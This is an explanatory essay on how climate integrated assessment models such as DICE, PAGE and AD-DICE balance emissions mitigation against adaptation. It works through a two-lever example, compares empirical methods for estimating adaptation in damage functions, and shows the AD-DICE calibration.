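# The Optimal Mix of Mitigation and Adaptation in Climate Integrated Assessment Models

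## The choice between cutting emissions and protecting against warming

Societies can respond to climate change through mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation means reducing net greenhouse gas emissions, which lowers warming for every country. Examples include replacing a coal plant with wind turbines, insulating a roof and planting a forest that absorbs carbon dioxide. Adaptation means spending money or changing behaviour so that a given amount of warming does less harm. Examples in de Bruin, Dellink and Tol's *AD-DICE* (2009) include dykes, new crop types and vaccinations, as well as smaller measures such as sunblock, air conditioning and a different choice of holiday destination.

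Cutting emissions and protecting against warming both cost money, and each reduces the harm left for the other to prevent. Economists use integrated assessment models (IAMs) to study how much to spend on each. These models combine an economy, its emissions, the climate and the resulting damages in one set of equations. Some IAMs only calculate the effects of a policy the user supplies. Others compare costs and benefits to find the best policy. The best known of these is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992.

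### Once round the DICE loop

Nordhaus's Nobel lecture, *Climate change* (2018), describes DICE as a circular flow: the economy produces emissions, emissions change the climate, the changed climate harms the economy, and policy in turn affects emissions. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the current version, which simulates this loop in five-year steps.

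The loop starts with world output, which depends on capital, labour and the level of technology. Production generates greenhouse gases in proportion to output, less the share that policy removes. This share is the emissions control rate, μ. If μ is 0.4, emissions are 40% lower than they would be with no climate policy.

Part of the carbon dioxide emitted each year stays in the air. The oceans and the land absorb the rest, but they take up a smaller share as they fill up. The concentration in the atmosphere determines how much extra heat the planet traps, and each doubling adds the same amount, enough in DICE to warm the surface by 3°C in the long run. The oceans warm slowly, so temperature lags behind concentration by decades.

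Warming causes damages, which DICE models as a fraction of output that rises with the square of temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss at 3.1% of world output for 3°C of warming above the pre-industrial level and 7.0% for 4.5°C, but warn that the evidence beyond 4°C is very thin. In the model, cutting emissions to zero would have cost 11% of output in 2020, and this cost falls to 2.7% by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper. The working-paper version, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), makes the cost of mitigation proportional to the fraction of emissions removed raised to the power 2.6, so removing half of emissions costs only about a sixth as much as removing all of them.

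People consume what is left of output after damages, mitigation costs and investment in new capital. An extra dollar of consumption adds less to welfare the richer people are. DICE adds up welfare over all future periods, weighting each by its population and by a discount factor. A computer then searches for the path of saving and emissions control that maximizes the total.

In the model, warming under current policies reaches 3.6°C in 2100, and damages that year equal 4.4% of output. On the optimal path, warming reaches 2.6°C and damages equal 2.3% of output, with 39% of emissions eliminated by 2050 and 84% by 2100. The gain is worth about $120 trillion in present value, slightly less than one year of world output. Barrage and Nordhaus call the path's assumptions highly optimistic because every nation takes part from 2025 and faces the same carbon price.

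DICE treats the world as a single region. In 1996, Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced a related model, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (RICE), which divides the world into several regions with their own economies. This division matters when countries pursue their own interests instead of a common one.

### The discount rate and the social cost of carbon

Most of the cost of cutting emissions comes early, and most of the benefit comes decades later. The choice between cutting emissions and protecting against warming therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the value of future costs and benefits. At 1% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today, compared with about $7,600 at 5%.

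The discount rate depends on how much weight the welfare of later generations gets compared with that of the present one. It also depends on economic growth, because if people in 2100 are much richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than for people now. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus discount the welfare of later generations by 1% a year and add 1.5 times the growth rate of consumption per head. Growth of 2% a year would then give a discount rate of 4%. The published version also corrects for risk, and its rate starts at 4.5% and declines over time.

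Economists have argued about these choices for more than three decades. Nordhaus describes one camp that reasons from ethics and generally arrives at a discount rate of about 1% a year. Another camp, which includes Nordhaus, looks at what other investments earn and arrives at about 5%. It argues that money for slowing climate change has to compete with other uses.

The dispute shows up most clearly in the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For a tonne emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus calculate $66 under current policies. With a constant discount rate, their figure is $32 at 5%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a separate model and reports $185 at 2%, very near the $176 from DICE. Much of the apparent disagreement between models therefore comes from the choice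 of discount rate.

A planner can also use the social cost of carbon to decide how far to cut emissions. Cutting a tonne is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm that tonne would do. Each further tonne costs more to cut, so the best point to stop is when the cost of cutting the last one equals the harm it would have caused. In DICE, this means that the optimal carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon, provided that the control rate is not at its upper or lower limit (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*).

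### The three parts of the climate bill

Standard DICE has one climate policy variable, the emissions control rate. Adding adaptation as a second variable requires more precise terms for damages, which de Bruin and colleagues define. Gross damages are the losses that warming would cause if nobody adapted. The protection level, P, is the fraction of gross damages that adaptation prevents, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Residual damages are the losses that remain after adaptation, so they equal gross damages multiplied by (1 − P). Net damages are residual damages plus the cost of adaptation.

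Climate change has three costs: mitigation, adaptation, and residual damages, which are the damages that remain after both. Residual damages count as a cost even though nobody chooses to spend money on them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, describes the problem as a balance between mitigating, adapting and accepting some damage. The best policy minimises the discounted sum of all three costs over time.

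A fixed budget prevents the most damage when the last dollar spent on emissions cuts prevents as much damage as the last dollar spent on adaptation. Suppose the last dollar spent on sea walls prevents $3 of damage and the last dollar spent on emissions cuts prevents $1.20, both in present value. Moving one dollar from emissions cuts to sea walls would then reduce total losses by $1.80, and further moves would keep reducing losses until the two amounts were equal. If the total budget can also vary, spending on each should continue until its last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of damage. The two budgets need not be equal, and a measure with a few very cheap options and many very expensive ones may deserve only a small budget.

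### A two-lever example

A small invented model makes the trade-off visible. Its numbers are illustrations and have no claim to be estimates. Suppose that climate change would cost 6% of GDP if nobody did anything about it. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses all spending to maximise total welfare, controls two levers. One is m, the share of warming that mitigation avoids. The other is the protection level P. The planner chooses both to minimise the total bill, as a percentage of GDP:

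Bill = 6(1 − m)(1 − P) + 5m² + 5P²

The first term is residual damages. Mitigation reduces warming, which lowers gross damages to 6(1 − m), and adaptation reduces those to a fraction (1 − P) of their size. The second and third terms are the costs of mitigation and adaptation. Both rise with the square of the effort, because a sensible planner uses the cheapest options first. Avoiding the first tenth of warming costs 0.05% of GDP, while avoiding the last tenth costs 0.95%. Among other simplifications, the model has a single period, and so no discounting, and its damages rise linearly with warming, whereas in DICE they rise with its square.

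With mitigation alone (P = 0), each additional unit of m saves 6 and costs 10m, the slope of 5m². The two are equal at m = 0.6, where the total cost is 4.2% of GDP, made up of 2.4 in residual damages and 1.8 in mitigation costs. Because adaptation has the same cost function here, using it alone gives the same result, with P = 0.6 and a total cost of 4.2% of GDP.

With both levers available, an additional unit of mitigation saves only 6(1 − P), since adaptation would have prevented some of that damage anyway. In the same way, an additional unit of adaptation saves 6(1 − m). The planner needs both conditions to hold at once:

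10m = 6(1 − P) and 10P = 6(1 − m)

The solution is m = P = 0.375, and the total cost falls to 3.75% of GDP. One further percentage point of either measure would cost about 0.0375% of GDP and save about the same amount, as the equal-savings rule requires.

| Policy | m | P | Residual damages | Mitigation cost | Adaptation cost | Total bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 6.000 | 0 | 0 | 6.000 |
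| Mitigation alone | 0.6 | 0 | 2.400 | 1.800 | 0 | 4.200 |
| Adaptation alone | 0 | 0.6 | 2.400 | 0 | 1.800 | 4.200 |
| Each set as if the other did not exist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.960 | 1.800 | 1.800 | 4.560 |
| Best combination | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.344 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 3.750 |

Residual damages under the best combination are almost the same as under mitigation alone, 2.344 against 2.4. Nearly all of the gain comes from lower total spending, 1.4% of GDP instead of 1.8%. The fourth row represents a government whose energy ministry and flood-defence ministry each plan as if the other did nothing. Together they leave the least damage of any policy in the table, but they spend so much that the country would be better off if only one of them acted.

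### Why the best policy uses both

Mitigation and adaptation are substitutes in this model, meaning that more of one lowers the marginal benefit of the other. The first step of mitigation is worth 6 per unit when nobody adapts and 3.75 when P is 0.375. This does not necessarily mean that the planner should pick one measure and drop the other.

Rising marginal costs are the reason to combine mitigation and adaptation rather than rely on one. If the planner uses mitigation alone, at m = 0.6, the next percentage point of mitigation would cost about 0.06% of GDP. The first percentage point of adaptation would cost 0.0005% of GDP and prevent damage worth 0.024%, nearly fifty times as much, so some adaptation is clearly worthwhile. Once it is in place, the most expensive part of the mitigation costs more than the damage it prevents. The planner cuts it back, which makes a little more adaptation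 worthwhile, and so on until both settle at 0.375. De Bruin and colleagues explain the mix in their own model the same way. The marginal costs of both measures rise more than proportionately, and this outweighs the fact that each measure makes the other less effective.

The result depends on how steeply costs rise. If the 5s in the bill were 2s, either measure alone could remove the whole problem for 2% of GDP, while the mixed policy that satisfies both conditions, m = P = 0.6, would cost 2.4%. The planner should then use only one measure. In this example, the mixed policy is cheaper only when the number is above 3. The case for a mixture therefore rests on the belief that neither measure can remove the whole problem cheaply. That belief is easy to defend for climate change, because past emissions have already committed the world to some warming and sea walls can't protect coral reefs.

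### PAGE and the on-or-off choice

PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) was an early IAM that included adaptation as a policy. Chris Hope, John Anderson and Paul Wenman built it for the European Commission, and their 1993 paper also appears in Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues' *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change* (1994). PAGE was ahead of its time in its treatment of uncertainty, with more than 80 inputs entered as ranges of possible values. It calculated the consequences of policies the user specified but did not optimise them.

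Hope and his co-workers compared taking no action on adaptation with an "aggressive" package, which consisted mainly of sea walls, better water management and limits on building in vulnerable places. They assumed the package would make the first 2°C of warming harmless to every economic sector and cut the damage from any further warming by up to 90%. Through 2100, at a discount rate of 5%, it cost about 0.5 trillion ECU (the European currency unit of the time, worth about a dollar) and prevented 17.5 trillion in economic damage. Aggressive emissions cuts without adaptation cost 2.7 trillion and prevented 2 trillion in damage.

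This is an extreme case of adaptation substituting for mitigation. The adaptation package left only about 0.3 trillion ECU of economic damage, far too little to justify emissions cuts costing 2.7 trillion. Hope and his co-workers could justify the cuts only by counting environmental and social losses, which they assumed adaptation would do little to reduce. Even if the whole world took part in the cuts, those losses had to be valued at twice the direct economic losses to justify them. De Bruin and colleagues reject the adaptation figures as unrealistic and inconsistent with the empirical literature of the period.

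The 1993 study would not have found the best mix even with better figures, because it compared only the two extremes. Users of PAGE could specify adaptation packages of other strengths and timings, but the model could not search between the extremes for the cheapest combination. In the two-lever example, suppose the planner can choose only P = 0 or P = 0.9. At P = 0.9, the best m is 0.06 and the total cost is 4.63% of GDP, most of it for very thorough protection. At P = 0, the best m is 0.6 and the total cost is 4.2%. The planner would therefore reject adaptation altogether, although a moderate amount of it, combined with less mitigation, would have reduced the total cost to 3.75%.

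## The adaptation already assumed inside damage estimates

The two-lever example starts from a loss of 6% of GDP in a world where nobody adapts, which no one has ever observed. Farmers plant different seeds when summers get hotter and households buy fans, so historical data only cover harm to people who had already adjusted somewhat. A damage function, the equation that converts a temperature into an economic loss, therefore always includes an assumption about adaptation, even when its builders don't mention one.

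An economist who wants to add adaptation to a model as a separate choice has to know how much adaptation the damage function already includes. Subtracting the benefits of adaptation makes sense if the function describes people who do nothing to adapt, but it counts the same protection twice if they have already adapted. The usual ways of estimating damages differ greatly in how much adaptation they include, and economists worked out many of these differences while debating damages to American farms.

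### Crop models and the dumb farmer

Agronomists can simulate a crop at higher temperatures and record the change in yield. An economist then puts a price on the lost grain. Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw (1994), in *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture*, called this the production-function approach and criticised how it represented farmers. Most studies at the time assumed little adaptation. Some allowed limited changes in fertiliser, irrigation or crop variety, but none let farmers switch to completely new crops or put the land to another use, an omission already nicknamed the "dumb-farmer scenario".

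Suppose a field earns $100 an acre from wheat. Warming cuts that to $40, but the field could now earn $80 from corn. Counting only wheat puts the loss at $60, but a farmer who switches to corn loses $20. In Mendelsohn and colleagues' own illustration, the land use changes from corn to pasture and finally to a retirement village as warming continues.

Crop simulations now often include some adaptation. In *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change on four major crops*, which covers maize, rice, soybean and wheat, simulated yields fall by an average of 11% without adaptation and 4.6% with it. If the two groups of simulations are otherwise alike, adaptation removes more than half of the loss. However, modellers choose which adjustments to include and usually assume that farmers make them, so the difference is better evidence of what adaptation could achieve than of what farmers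 will do.

### Reading adaptation from land prices

Mendelsohn and colleagues proposed to infer adaptation from farmland prices. They called their method Ricardian, after David Ricardo, who traced rents to the productivity of land. In a competitive market, the rent on a field equals the profit from its most valuable use, and its price reflects all its future rent. If a warm county and a cool one are otherwise similar, researchers can use the difference between their land prices to estimate how climate affects profits after farmers have chosen crops and equipment to suit the local climate, without knowing what those choices were.

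Profit is what remains after the farmer has paid for seed, water and machinery. A Ricardian estimate therefore includes the running costs of adaptation as well as its benefits, so it measures net damages, while a change in yield excludes those costs.

The study compared land values in almost 3,000 US counties with 30-year averages of temperature and rainfall in January, April, July and October. It controlled for soil, altitude, income and population density. Mendelsohn and colleagues then applied a uniform warming of 5°F (2.8°C) and 8% more rain to the whole country.

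The result depended on how much weight each county received. Weighting counties by the share of land under crops favours the grain belt, and on that basis warming cost 4–5% of annual farm revenue, about a third of the loss in earlier production-function estimates for grains. Weighting by crop revenue gives more influence to the irrigated fruit and vegetable farms of the West and South, and warming then produced a gain of about 1%. Neither figure includes changes in food prices or the fertilising effect of extra carbon dioxide.

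Both results depend on the assumption that the economy has completely adapted to its present climate, so that land prices have settled at their long-run level. The method also assumes that a warmer Iowa would adapt completely to its new climate.

### Objections to the Ricardian method

Mendelsohn and colleagues had left irrigation out of their main regressions because it is itself a response to climate, and reported that adding it made no significant difference. Schlenker, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) challenged this treatment in *Will U.S. Agriculture Really Benefit from Global Warming?*. Many farms in the dry West receive water from distant rivers and snowfields through canals that the government subsidised, and this cheap water raises the price of their land. In a regression that pools these farms with rain-fed ones, hot weather can appear to add value that actually comes from the canals.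 Warming would bring western temperatures to other regions but not subsidised water, and somebody would have to pay for any new supply.

Comparing land prices across places also leaves out almost all of the cost of moving from one climate to another, because farms in each place adapted to their climate long ago. Quiggin and Horowitz (1999), in a comment on the 1994 article, describe its estimates as a comparison of equilibrium rents before and after a one-time change in climate. A farmer who switches from wheat to cotton has to scrap machinery before it wears out and learn to grow an unfamiliar crop, and the region needs new mills and warehouses. These costs depend on how fast the climate changes.

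In a 2000 paper on adaptation, Stephen Schneider, William Easterling and Linda Mearns argued that critics of the "dumb farmer" assumption can make the opposite mistake of assuming a clairvoyant farmer, who recognises every change in climate at once and responds perfectly. Real farmers have to pick out a slow trend from large swings in the weather. After three hot summers, a farmer can't tell whether the climate has changed or the summers were bad luck, and may adapt too late or to a trend that doesn't exist. Damage estimates are generally high if they assume fixed behaviour and low if they assume complete adaptation.

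### Weather shocks and slow trends

Comparing different places always carries the risk that they differ in some way the researcher has missed, such as their water supply. Panel studies reduce this risk by following the same places over many years. The simplest version fits an equation of this form:

Outcome in place i and year t = β × temperature + (fixed effect of place i) + (fixed effect of year t) + error

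The place effect absorbs everything permanent about a county, including its soil and canals. The year effect absorbs events that hit every county at once, such as a fall in the wheat price. The estimate of β, the harm from an extra degree, therefore comes from comparing a county's unusually hot years with its ordinary ones.

This makes the estimate more credible as a measure of weather's effects, but it captures only the responses available within a year. A farmer can irrigate more during a heatwave, but by then it is too late to plant another variety. β will therefore usually overstate the harm from a lasting change. It can also understate the harm, because farmers can pump extra groundwater through one dry summer but may run out if every summer is dry.

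Long-difference studies use slow trends instead. They compare each county's average outcome and temperature at two dates decades apart to test whether counties that warmed more did worse. Farmers had decades to adjust, so if they adapted well, the long-difference β should be much smaller than the panel β. The gap between the two estimates shows how much harm adaptation offset. Marshall Burke and Kyle Emerick made this comparison for US agriculture in *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2016) and found that long-run adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run harm from extreme heat, and more likely none of it.

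| Method | What the researcher compares | Adaptation inside the estimate | Adaptation costs inside the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop simulation with fixed behaviour | The same field at two temperatures | None | None |
| Panel study | Hot and ordinary years in the same place | Responses possible within a year | Only if the outcome is profit or income |
| Long difference | Places that warmed by different amounts | Whatever people did over those decades | Only if the outcome is profit or income |
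| Ricardian | Places with different long-standing climates | All long-run adjustment | Running costs, but few transition costs |

### Deaths from heat and the hidden cost of avoiding them

Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs*, combined the panel approach with comparisons between places. They collected death rates by age group from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population. They used year-to-year changes in weather to estimate how many deaths an extra hot or cold day causes, and let this effect vary with a region's income and long-run average temperature. Hot days kill fewer people in places that are used to heat and in richer places. They used these patterns to project deaths in 24,378 regions, each about the size of a US county.

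Under a high-emissions scenario, with median warming of 3.7°C above the 2001–2010 level, climate change would cause 221 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 if incomes and protection stayed as they are. Income growth would lower the figure to 104, and adaptation to the hotter climate would lower it further to 73.

Those 73 deaths are residual damages. Calculating net damages also requires the cost of adaptation, but nobody could list everything people do to avoid dying of heat, let alone price it. Carleton and colleagues inferred the cost from behaviour. They assumed that people buy protection until the last bit costs as much as it is worth, so they could use the observed benefit of a small additional adaptation as a measure of its cost.

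Seattle and Houston have similar incomes, but a 30°C day raises the death rate of people over 64 about 15 times as much in Seattle as in Houston. Houston has about 26 such days a year and air conditioning in every home, while Seattle has almost no such days and air conditioning in only 27% of homes. Under the method, this difference is evidence that giving Seattle Houston's level of protection would cost more than it is worth.

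Carleton and colleagues estimated the cost of a large change in climate by dividing the change into small steps, inferring the cost of each step and adding up the results. Total costs are lower than total benefits because early investments become more valuable as warming continues. Suppose an air conditioner only just pays for itself in a town with ten dangerously hot days a year. When the town has thirty, the air conditioner costs about the same and gives three times the protection.

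The inferred cost of adaptation is equivalent to about 12 deaths per 100,000 people, converted using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Adaptation prevents 31 deaths per 100,000, so it is worth more than twice what it costs. The remaining deaths and the adaptation costs together are equivalent to 85 deaths per 100,000, or 3.2% of world GDP. This estimate is very uncertain, and the middle half of the simulations ranges from a gain of 5.4% of GDP to a loss of 9.1%.

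| Region, 2100 | Change in deaths per 100,000 | Adaptation cost (equivalent deaths per 100,000) | Total cost (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73 | 12 | 3.2 |
| United States | −0.2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| China | 1.4 | 18 | 1.9 |
| India | 61 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Pakistan | 322 | 54 | 27.5 |

Americans would pay to keep their death rate flat as the climate changes, so a count of deaths alone would show no harm to health in the United States. In India, the harm would mostly take the form of shorter lives.

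The method makes the strong assumption that each region acts like a single well-informed person who can rent any equipment at a fair price. If a poor family can't borrow the money for an air conditioner worth buying, the benefit of the next unit of protection exceeds its cost, so the method overstates the cost. Where a government subsidises electricity, households pay only part of its true cost, and the method omits the rest. Carleton and colleagues also warn that the differences between rich and poor places, or hot and cool ones, are associations and may have causes other than income or climate.

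These numbers also imply a protection level, P. Adaptation prevents 31 of the 104 deaths that remain after income growth, so P is about 0.3. If income growth also counts as adaptation, the baseline is 221 deaths and P is 0.67. Both values come from the same projection, so a model builder has to know which baseline each one uses.

### How much farmers adapt

According to Stanford University (2025), earlier crop studies assumed either "perfect" adaptation or none at all. Hultgren, Nath and colleagues (2025) estimated adaptation in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, using data on six staple crops in 12,658 regions of 54 countries, covering two-thirds of the world's crop calories. They assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar decisions, which let them estimate the effect of those decisions without observing them.

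Each degree of global warming reduces food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Under high emissions, adaptation and income growth together offset 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century. Under moderate emissions, they offset only 6% and 12%. The results differ greatly between crops. Adaptation reduces rice losses by 79% in 2100 but has no statistically detectable effect on wheat losses.

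The worst losses occur in rich farming regions with mild climates, such as the US Midwest, where yields could fall by up to 41% under very high emissions. Farmers there have had little reason to prepare for heat. Farmers in hot regions have already made many of the adjustments, and further warming does less harm there. This complicates the usual expectation that rich places will adapt best.

The 34% reduction is much smaller than the reduction of more than half in the crop simulations, even though it includes the effect of income growth. The comparison is loose because the simulations cover fewer crops and different scenarios, but it suggests that assumed adaptation can be far more effective than what farmers actually do. The figures measure yields and leave out what farmers spend on adapting, so a modeller who uses them to estimate residual damages still has to add those costs.

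### Fifty years of slow progress

The mortality and crop studies both use differences between places to predict how people will adapt over time. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, tested whether societies have become less sensitive to the climate over the last half-century. They studied 21 outcomes with at least 20 years of data each, including deaths, crop yields, crime, conflict, economic growth and storm damage. For each outcome, they fitted a panel equation in which β could change from decade to decade. A falling β would mean that the same rise in temperature, or the same storm, does less harm than before. The test counts any source of protection as adaptation, including better hospitals and higher incomes.

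Sensitivity fell significantly for six of the 21 outcomes, including US maize yields, US violent crime and European wheat yields. It rose for five, including maize and soy yields in Brazil and civil conflict in Africa. The other ten showed no significant change, though some of those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. Poor weather records from earlier decades may explain part of the apparent increase in Brazil.

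In the United States, the effect of a 35°C day on the death rate declined through the 2000s but then rose almost to its level in the 1970s and 1980s. France became much better at preventing heat deaths after the summer of 2003, but it had started unusually far behind and only caught up with the rest of Europe.

Burke and colleagues don't think this contradicts the studies that compare places. Houston's resistance to heat may have developed over many decades, through changes in buildings and habits. Carleton and colleagues, by contrast, update each region's protection in their projections as its 30-year average temperature rises. If real adjustment takes longer, people will suffer more as the climate warms than the projections imply, even if the final level of protection is right.

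*Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, an essay by an environmental economist, offers a less pessimistic reading of the evidence. It argues that adaptation driven by economic development dominates many, if not most, climate-dependent outcomes.

### What the DICE damage function contains

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%. They take 1.6% from a synthesis of published damage studies, then add 1% for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and 0.5%, based on judgement, for effects that the studies leave out. Their damage equation has no separate term for adaptation.

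The adaptation in DICE is therefore whatever the underlying studies happened to include. Such mixtures are common. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost of carbon*, for example, pools 1,010 simulation-based and statistical yield estimates from 56 studies. Its plotted temperature curves exclude adaptation, so a modeller could reasonably subtract adaptation from them. There is no such simple rule for a total that also draws on land values, weather shocks and expert judgement. The allowance for tipping points is even harder to interpret, because nobody has observed how people adapt to one.

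The choice of data can build adaptation into a damage estimate unnoticed. FUND, another cost-benefit IAM, bases its estimates of heat and cold deaths on data from 20 cities, mostly in rich and temperate countries. People in rich cities are better protected than most of the world. Carleton and colleagues calculate that a 35°C day causes 7.8 deaths per 100,000 older people in countries with mortality data and 11.7 in places without such data. They project 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, compared with 0.33 in FUND's reference scenario, although the two estimates also differ in other ways, including the diseases they cover.

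Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, go further and reject the whole body of estimates as unscientific. They object, among other things, that the estimates neglect tipping points and that economists assume climate change can't harm sectors sheltered from the weather, such as indoor manufacturing. In the two-lever example, that assumption amounts to setting P at 1 for most of the economy at no cost. They were writing about the 2018 version of DICE, which put the loss at 3°C at 2.1%. The current version's figure is about 50% higher and includes tipping points, but its basic method of building a total from published studies remains open to their criticism.

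### Counting the same protection twice

The two-lever example shows how much a mistaken baseline can distort a model's results. A society that relies on adaptation alone has residual damages of 2.4% of GDP and net damages of 4.2%. Suppose a researcher publishes one of those figures as "the damage from climate change", and a modeller mistakes it for gross damages, substitutes it for the 6 in the formula and adds an adaptation lever.

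| Figure used as gross damages (% of GDP) | m and P chosen | Total bill the model predicts | Total bill society pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (correct) | 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4.2 (net damages) | 0.296 | 2.96 | 3.85 |
| 2.4 (residual damages) | 0.194 | 1.94 | 4.28 |

Using net damages by mistake makes both mitigation and adaptation too weak and the forecast far too optimistic, although the resulting policy costs only 0.1% of GDP more than the best one. Using residual damages is worse because it costs society 4.28% of GDP, slightly more than ignoring one of the two measures and using the other well.

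Modellers can also count adaptation costs twice. The costs that Carleton and colleagues infer already include air conditioning bought to prevent deaths, so adding a separate estimate of household spending on cooling counts some of that spending again.

A model with only a mitigation lever can recommend the right emissions cut even if adaptation is implicit, provided that its damage function describes net damages correctly at every level of warming. In the two-lever example, gross damages are G = 6(1 − m). The best protection level is then G/10, and net damages are G − G²/20. A planner who minimises net damages plus the mitigation cost, 5m², chooses m = 0.375, as before. Standard DICE could therefore get the emissions cut right, but if people adapt less well than its damage function implies, it will recommend too small a cut. The model also does not show how much adaptation it assumes or what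 that adaptation costs. To make adaptation a separate choice, de Bruin and colleagues first had to split the DICE damages into residual damages and adaptation costs.

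## Adding an adaptation decision to DICE

In 1998, Richard Tol and Samuel Fankhauser surveyed 20 IAMs and found only one, PAGE, that treated adaptation as a policy for every kind of damage. Tol later added coastal protection to FUND as a continuous choice, but this covered only sea-level rise. In 2009, de Bruin and colleagues published AD-DICE (Adaptation in DICE), which extends the choice to all the damages in DICE and searches for the best combination of adaptation and mitigation.

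AD-DICE treats adaptation as a policy variable. Some economists object to this because households and farmers do most adaptation on their own. De Bruin and colleagues reply that many measures are public, and that even private measures are decisions made by someone in the region. They also doubt that markets would reach the best level unaided, since people lack information about the future climate and some projects are too big for private buyers. The protection level in AD-DICE is therefore what a well-informed planner would choose, which may be more than people do in practice.

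### One damage curve becomes two

AD-DICE builds on the 1999 version of DICE, which moves in ten-year steps and has a single equation for damages. AD-DICE replaces it with three:

Gross damages: GD/Y = α1T + α2T^α3

Residual damages: RD = GD × (1 − P)

Protection costs: PC/Y = γ1P^γ2

Y is world output, T is warming in °C since 1900, and P is the protection level. The α parameters set how fast damages grow with warming, and the γ parameters set how fast the cost of protection grows with P. Since γ2 is greater than 1, each additional unit of protection costs more than the last. The original DICE equation measures only net damages.

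The cost equation contains P but not T, so preventing 30% of the damage costs the same share of output at 1°C of warming as at 4°C. With the parameters that de Bruin and colleagues fitted, that share is 0.15%. This adaptation prevents damage worth 0.11% of output at 1°C, which is less than it costs, and 1.86% at 4°C. Leaving temperature out of the cost is a strong simplification, because a sea wall that holds back a third of the flooding would presumably have to be higher and longer in a much hotter world.

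### Fitting five numbers

DICE gives only the sum of residual damages and protection costs, not the amount of each. De Bruin and colleagues therefore combined DICE with ranges from other studies. With temperature held on DICE's optimal path and P at its best level in every decade, they searched for the five parameter values that brought AD-DICE's net damages as close as possible to those in DICE.

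They also imposed limits at one calibration point, 2.3°C of warming, which DICE reaches after 130 years, when the concentration of carbon dioxide has doubled. At that point, P had to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, a range taken from studies published between 1994 and 2000. Protection costs had to be 7–25% of total damages and 0.1–0.5% of GDP, limits taken from a 1998 review of climate impacts.

| Parameter | Role | Fitted value |
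|---|---|---|
| α1 | Damage that rises in proportion to warming | 0.0012 |
| α2 | Size of the damage that accelerates with warming | 0.0023 |
| α3 | How sharply that damage accelerates | 2.32 |
| γ1 | Cost of preventing all damage, as a share of output | 0.115 |
| γ2 | How steeply protection costs rise | 3.60 |

The fit is very close. De Bruin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.99 from a test of whether the two sets of net damages are equal, and say it may be read as the chance that they are. But a high p-value means only that there was no sign of a difference in the test, which is unsurprising when the fitting procedure was designed to remove differences. AD-DICE also reproduces the damages in a DICE scenario without mitigation, which is a more useful check because temperatures go higher there than in the run used for fitting.

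Neither check provides much evidence about the split between damage and protection. With the fitted values, P at the calibration point is 0.30, the lowest value the limits allowed. The literature's range therefore seems to have determined the amount of adaptation in the model, and a lower minimum might well have produced less adaptation.

### Finding the best level of protection

As in the two-lever example, the best P is the point where one more step of protection costs as much as the damage it prevents:

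GD/Y = γ1γ2P^(γ2 − 1)

With the fitted values, γ1γ2 is 0.414 and the condition becomes GD/Y = 0.414P^2.6. Solving for P gives

P = ((GD/Y) / 0.414)^(1/2.6)

At 2.5°C of warming, the two parts of gross damages are 0.0012 × 2.5 = 0.0030 and 0.0023 × 2.5^2.32 = 0.0193, which add up to 2.23% of output. Dividing 0.0223 by 0.414 gives 0.0538, and raising that to the power 1/2.6 gives a P of about 0.325. Protection at this level costs 0.115 × 0.325^3.6, or 0.20% of output, and leaves residual damages of 1.5% of output. The same steps give the figures for 4°C.

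| % of output unless stated | 2.5°C | 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Gross damages | 2.23 | 6.21 |
| Best protection level, P (fraction) | 0.325 | 0.48 |
| Damages avoided | 0.72 | 3.00 |
| Protection costs | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Residual damages | 1.50 | 3.22 |
| Net damages | 1.70 | 4.05 |

Between the two cases, gross damages almost triple and spending on protection quadruples, but P rises by only about half. The cost of each additional unit of protection rises so steeply that residual damages more than double despite the extra spending.

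Preventing 15% of gross damages costs only about 0.01% of output, while preventing half costs 0.95% and preventing everything costs 11.5%. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that complete adaptation can never be optimal, but under their equations it becomes optimal once gross damages reach 41.4% of output. That would take more than 9°C of warming, far outside the range where either the damage curve or the adaptation cost curve should be trusted.

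### Why the benefit-cost ratio is always 3.6

In both columns of the table, the damages that adaptation avoids are 3.6 times what it costs. This follows from the algebra. Avoided damages are P × GD/Y. At the best P, gross damages equal γ1γ2P^(γ2 − 1), so

Avoided damages / Y = P × γ1γ2P^(γ2 − 1) = γ2 × γ1P^γ2 = γ2 × PC/Y

Whenever the planner chooses P freely, total benefits divided by total costs equal γ2, which is 3.6. This ratio does not depend on the temperature, the discount rate or the size of gross damages. In the two-lever example, protection costs 5P², so the exponent is 2 and adaptation always returns twice its cost. The best combination in that example spends 0.703% of GDP on adaptation and avoids damages of 1.406% of GDP.

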